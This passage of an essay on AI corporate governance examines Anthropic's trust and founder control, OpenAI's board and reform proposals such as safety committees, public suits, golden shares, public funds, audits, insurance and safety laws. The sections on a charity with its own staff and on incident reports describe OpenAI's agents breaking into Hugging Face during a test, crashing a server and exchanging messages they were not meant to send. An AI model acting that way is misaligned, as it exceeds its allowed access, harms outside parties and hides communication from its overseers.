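That argument was about Anthropic before the listing. An investor who now thinks the trust is wasting his money cannot terminate it, even if every other public shareholder agrees with him. The founders could, but they may not share his objection. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

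### Who guards the guardian

A body meant to protect the public answers to whoever can remove it, and to no one if nobody can. If investors hold that power, the body will be weakest when protecting the public is most expensive. If the founders hold it, the body answers to the managers whose decisions it should be checking.

Every arrangement in this field has at least one of these problems. The Danish foundations come closest to the guardian nobody can remove, and their companies do about as well as others, but most of those foundations only have to keep a brewery or a drug company healthy. A mistake about AI could do much more harm. OpenAI's old board was also unremovable on paper, yet its staff and Microsoft removed most of it within five days. So even a guardian that does not formally answer to anyone may be controlled in practice by whoever can do the company the most damage.

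Splitting the power of removal can reduce the problem, because a rule that requires two groups with different interests to agree is harder to abuse than one that lets either group act alone. Anthropic's founders need the agreement of its employees. But the two groups work in the same building, hold the same shares and are likely to hear the same account of any quarrel. Investors and employees, or founders and an outside body, would be more likely to disagree, so their agreement would be better evidence that a removal was justified.

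The trustees would also be harder to overrule if they had filled the trust's empty seats, knew the company's models well and had explained their reasons in public. Mowshowitz doubts that the present trust is equipped for this, and describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees in office in October was an AI safety researcher. The empty seats are harder to defend than the lack of researchers, because a former central banker may be better than a researcher at telling a chief executive something unwelcome, and trustees can hire experts.

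### For and against founder control

Anthropic's prospectus described the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the arrangement is meant to let them serve the public good while protecting them from market forces.

Founder control does protect a company against the simplest kind of amoral drift, a takeover by a less scrupulous bidder. No such bidder can buy control of Anthropic, and investors who dislike a delay cannot elect new directors. Control is also less concentrated than at some other companies. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX. The founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and they have pledged to give to charity most of what they would gain from a higher share price.

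Shareholders may not lose out when some shares carry extra votes. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of all American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But sought-after founders find it easier to demand extra votes, so their companies may have been better to begin with. Ritter's figures also measure only returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

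The main objection is that the founders are also the managers. Outsiders who worry about a chief executive usually rely on the shareholders, or the board acting for them, to remove him. At Anthropic the chief executive has one of the seven votes over the share that elects three directors, and his sister has another. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety and who could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18bn to settle those concerns.

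Good intentions may not help much if the founders believe that a delay does no good, because someone who sincerely cares about strangers could believe that and still release the product every time. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents automating AI research as central to Anthropic's business and predicts that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, though it would let in outside evaluators.

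Voting control also doesn't protect a company from pressure by suppliers and lenders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets. Such commitments give a company a strong reason to launch products on time, whoever elects its directors. But Anthropic had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could easily afford a delay that cost $2bn.

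### The dangerous product at Anthropic

Suppose the company in our example has Anthropic's structure.

| Test | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whose interests must the directors serve? | Shareholders' money, the people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, in whatever balance they choose |
| Who appoints and removes them? | The trust chooses four and the founders decide the other three |
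| Who can sue them? | Shareholders with at least $2m of shares, if the directors fail to balance the three interests |
| Who must be told? | Shareholders and the public through financial reports, shareholders at least every two years on the public benefit, and the trust before certain major steps |

The directors may lawfully release the product or delay it. Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so shareholders would find it hard to complain of a delay. But Anthropic's board has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. The trust probably could not sue over how the directors balanced competing interests, because its single share has no claim on profits and so is unlikely to meet the $2m stock threshold for suing.

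The founders would have little financial reason to hurry. If each owned 1.4% of the company, an early release would be worth about $21m to each on average, or about $4m after giving the promised 80% to charity. A founder willing to give up $4m of a large fortune to spare strangers an expected loss of $4.5bn would wait. One who voted for release would more likely be thinking about a rival than about money.

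If the founders wanted to release the product and the trust's four directors wanted to delay it, the four would outvote the other three. The founders could then accept the decision or ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. They would have to explain to several thousand people why a 1% chance of disaster was acceptable. That would be difficult, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and the engineers who wrote the estimate would also be voting.

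If the founders' three directors wanted to delay and the trust's four wanted to release, the trustees could replace their own directors if they heard about the estimate and agreed with the founders. If the trustees disagreed, the founders could try to overrule them with the employees' help, and the override would then protect the public.

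## Proposals for giving the public a claim on the board

The people at risk in our example have no say in who sits on Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. Reformers have proposed several ways to give the public more influence over a company's directors. Critics think the law should instead make it expensive or illegal for any company to endanger strangers, whoever its directors serve.

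### A safety committee on every board

The law professors Fan and Nguyen want states to require every AI startup's board to have an AI safety committee. They model it on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them. The safety committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts on AI safety. It would recommend a risk management system to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit this would cost startups money they need for building models, but they think the dangers justify it.

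The proposal would change what directors know more than whom they serve, since Fan and Nguyen want safety to be a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". In our example, the committee would probably find the engineers' estimate, but an ordinary company's board could read it and still release the product to benefit its shareholders.

The committee could still prevent some bad releases, because directors who have read an expert warning will find it harder to ignore the danger. Delaware judges already push boards to watch for safety risks. In 2019 they let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Legislators could also let the committee stop a release, as OpenAI's can. But its members would have little reason to use that power unless legislators also gave them a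 duty to the public.

### A charity with its own staff

OpenAI's committee already has a duty to the public, but it may lack the means to act on it. Not For Private Gain calls for the OpenAI Foundation to have an independent chief executive and staff who oversee the company. It has also asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. These changes would mostly affect what the directors find out.

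In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a test of its models but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the testing. Part-time directors would have heard about this only if managers had told them. A Foundation employee with access to the incident reports could have phoned the committee's chair on 27 June. In our example, such an employee might find the engineers' estimate before managers decide whether the launch is a safety matter.

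Sceptics could cite OpenAI's separate board, whose members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, but that board had almost nobody working for it inside the company. Separate directors without staff will know too little, and directors who sit on both the charity's board and the company's will have a conflict of interest. A charity with separate directors and its own staff would avoid both problems, though OpenAI's employees could still force it to back down, as they did in 2023.

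### Letting the public sue

Hansmann argued in 1981 that a nonprofit's donors and customers should be able to sue its directors. Legislators could extend that right to public-interest groups, and apply it to the directors of public benefit corporations as well as charities. The US Clean Water Act is a useful model. It lets people affected by a factory's pollution sue if the factory breaks the limits in its permit. They must first give the government 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot go ahead if the government is already suing. Any fine goes to the Treasury, so plaintiffs do not profit from it.

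A group that learned of the engineers' estimate could then ask a judge to stop the launch. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation need only weigh the strangers' losses, so the group would probably lose unless the directors had ignored those losses altogether. It would have a better chance against OpenAI's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

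Opponents of letting the public sue boards fear that cranks and competitors would use the suits to hold up useful products. Musk's case against OpenAI makes the worry about competitors reasonable. Legislators could exclude competitors, require a judge's permission as Britain does for shareholders, and let plaintiffs win court orders but not damages. Timing is harder to fix. If a product launches in a week, a 60-day notice period would end too late to stop it, but without any notice the attorney general would have no chance to take over the case.

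### Golden shares

A golden share gives a government special powers over a company, such as a veto on mergers, however little of the company it owns. British governments kept such shares in the 1980s and 1990s when they sold off utilities and defence companies. According to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the corporate governance research network ECGI, the EU's highest court ruled on golden shares 18 times between 2000 and 2013 and let only two arrangements stand. The court thought broad vetoes deterred investors. In a Belgian case, it accepted that a government could use a golden share to protect the country's energy supply, provided the powers were narrow and judges could review how the government used them.

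Donald Trump revived the idea in the United States in June 2025, when he let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in return for a golden share. Trump (2025) confirmed in a letter that he holds the share himself. That September, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that production would stop in November. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the chief executive by phone that Trump would use his power to prevent it. The company reversed its decision within days, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*.

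In our example, an official with a veto could stop the launch with a phone call, faster than any lawsuit could, if he had seen the estimate and wanted to stop it. Another official might let the launch go ahead to beat a foreign rival. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, made a similar point about steelworkers in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026). He thought the golden share would help their union a great deal under a consistently pro-union president, but called it "a wild card" under any other. The share also doesn't stop U.S. Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants within the country, which is one of the union's worries.

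### Public ownership

Other proposals would give the government ordinary shares. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require large AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), seven commissioners would run the fund and use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. Their goals would include public safety, worker welfare and the fund's solvency, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government would also get board seats and that companies might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

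OpenAI has suggested a much smaller claim for the public. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) describes a reported plan for leading AI companies to put 5% of their shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money. Sam Altman supported the plan by arguing that the public should share in AI's profits, not that it should have a say in companies' decisions.

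If the public fund owned half of the company in our example, an early release would earn the fund $750m on average, while strangers would lose $4.5bn. Commissioners who cared about the public as a whole would vote to delay, at least if most of the strangers were American. But an official whose job was to make the fund grow would consider only the $750m.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) considers this the more likely outcome. It argues that Norway's public fund has not made the oil companies it invests in any greener, while Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, similarly warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the government's shares. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that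 the US federal government had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026.

A golden share that pays no dividends, such as U.S. Steel's, avoids this conflict, but a president could still use its power for political reasons. Legislators could follow Belgium's example by allowing a veto only on published safety grounds and letting the company appeal. But such a veto is almost a licensing system, which would make more sense if it applied to every company that sells the product. European governments gave up their golden shares more easily where a regulator already protected the public, as in Britain's water and electricity industries.

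Presidents can also influence boards without owning any of the company. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump pressed it to, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Directors who give way like this are answering to the president, but no law requires anyone to tell the public when or why it happened.

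### Directors chosen by employees or by lottery

In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed letting employees elect at least 40% of the directors of very large American companies, but the bill never became law. As in Germany, employee directors might not vote as outsiders would like. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that at AI companies, employees' shares would give these directors a further reason to favour profit. Legislators could limit the vote to staff who own no shares, but few of an AI company's researchers would then qualify.

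A panel of citizens would have less money at stake. Aviv Ovadya, an American technologist, has argued since 2021 that technology companies should hand some policy questions to people chosen by lottery, who would hear from experts before deciding. Meta has run similar panels, including one on AI chatbots, but it did not have to follow their advice. A panel could have more power if the law let it appoint a director.

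If a citizens' panel appointed one of seven directors, that director would have to persuade three others to delay the launch. People chosen for the panel by lottery would probably know little about AI or running companies, but they would only have to choose between candidates, and most shareholders also know little about the directors they elect. Deciding who should be in the lottery would be harder, since the disaster's victims might live in any country.

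### Outside audits and incident reports

Listed companies must pay independent accountants to check their figures, and some reformers want a similar check on AI companies' safety. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that would require developers to submit each new model to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. An evaluator who could see the company's risk assessments might learn of the engineers' estimate before the launch.

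The institute points out that the evaluator could not stop the release, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on how well the agency was staffed. Making every company wait for a result would solve this but could be very expensive. If the agency held up ten products for as long as in our example, and only one of them was dangerous, the delays would cost $20bn and prevent $5bn of expected harm. Requiring companies to wait is worthwhile only if the tests are quick or the agency can tell which products need them.

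Auditors also tend to please whoever pays them. Economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund.

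Through compulsory incident reports, the public would learn about dangers a company has already discovered. The reports are of little use against a disaster that comes without warning, and companies can be slow to notice what has gone wrong. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Since May, however, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages they were not supposed to send, and a regulator who knew this might have asked questions before July.

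### Making companies pay for the harm

Friedman, Jensen, and Hansmann and Kraakman would mostly leave boards to serve shareholders and would protect the public through other laws, the simplest of which is liability.

Liability stops working when a company cannot pay for the harm, as in our example. Making the company liable even if it had not been careless would not help, because it still could not pay more than $50bn.

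Compulsory insurance could help because it would make the company pay for the risk before the launch. Suppose the law requires the company to insure against harm beyond the $50bn it can pay itself, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects. Delaying the launch costs $2bn and removes the need for the insurance.

| Insurance the law requires | Insurer's estimate of the risk | Premium | Average cost of release, including the company's own $0.5bn | Choice of a board that serves shareholders |
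|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | $0.5bn | Release |
| $100bn | 1% | $1bn | $1.5bn | Release |
| $450bn | 0.2% | $0.9bn | $1.4bn | Release |
| $450bn | 1% | $4.5bn | $5bn | Delay |

The premium has to be more than $1.5bn to change the decision. To charge that much, the insurer would have to see the engineers' estimate or reach a similar figure itself, and it would have a strong reason to try. But nobody sells a policy that large. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700bn of capital to cover every kind of disaster. A strict insurance requirement would in effect ban the product. That is a good result here, but it would be a bad one for a useful product whose risk nobody could remove.

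Under a compromise in the nuclear industry, American power stations must carry insurance, and all of them must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16bn, which is generally the limit of the operators' liability. The United States relies on a regulator, which licenses the plants, to keep the risk low.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested punishing companies for smaller accidents that show they took a risk of catastrophe. Suppose an early release also had a 20% chance of causing a minor accident. A court could then award $22.5bn in extra damages if the accident happened, an expected cost of $4.5bn, which would lead the board to delay the release. The US Supreme Court's guidance would probably prevent an award that large, because it has said that such damages should rarely be ten or more times the harm the plaintiffs suffered.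 For a minor accident that did $100m of harm, the extra damages would probably stay below $1bn.

### Rules that bind every company

A safety rule can work even when a disaster would cause more damage than anyone could pay for. If the law forbade companies to release a product with a known 1% chance of killing thousands of people, the board in our example would have to delay the release. Delaware law would not let its directors choose to break the rule and pay the fine.

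Current rules are weaker than that. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that train the largest AI models and have more than $500m in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their assessment of those risks when they release a new model. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, far less than the $1.5bn at stake in our example.

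SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk its plan will allow. OpenAI published a plan in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, partly because it leaves out a promise to stop developing a model that becomes critically dangerous. Companies risk a penalty under SB 53 if they break these plans, so they have a reason to promise less.

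California's SB 53 may help the public most by protecting staff who assess catastrophic risks. Engineers at a company developing a large AI model could take their risk estimate to the state's attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish them. The company must also let staff report dangers anonymously and pass the reports to its directors at least every three months. Even a board that serves only shareholders must receive these reports, although a warning sent just after one quarterly meeting might not reach the directors until after the model is launched.

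The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, not just follow their own plans. Releasing a model with a known danger that the company could remove would be hard to reconcile with this duty. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a company withdraw a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of $50bn, the maximum fine would be $1.5bn, but losing the European market could cost much more.

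These duties do not depend on a company's mission or on who chose its directors. xAI could give up its benefit corporation status with a state filing, but it cannot avoid SB 53 so easily. Governments can also act without a specific rule. In 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, according to Ziady's source.

However, regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and legislators can repeal laws. Just Security reports that the Trump administration wants Congress not to regulate the most advanced AI and to override state rules on it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress.

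Whom directors serve still matters because companies also try to influence the rules. A ban on early release would cost the shareholders in our example $1.5bn on average, so directors who served only them would have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying against it. If the strangers' expected loss of $4.5bn were spread evenly over ten million people, each would expect to lose $450, and few would hire a lobbyist.
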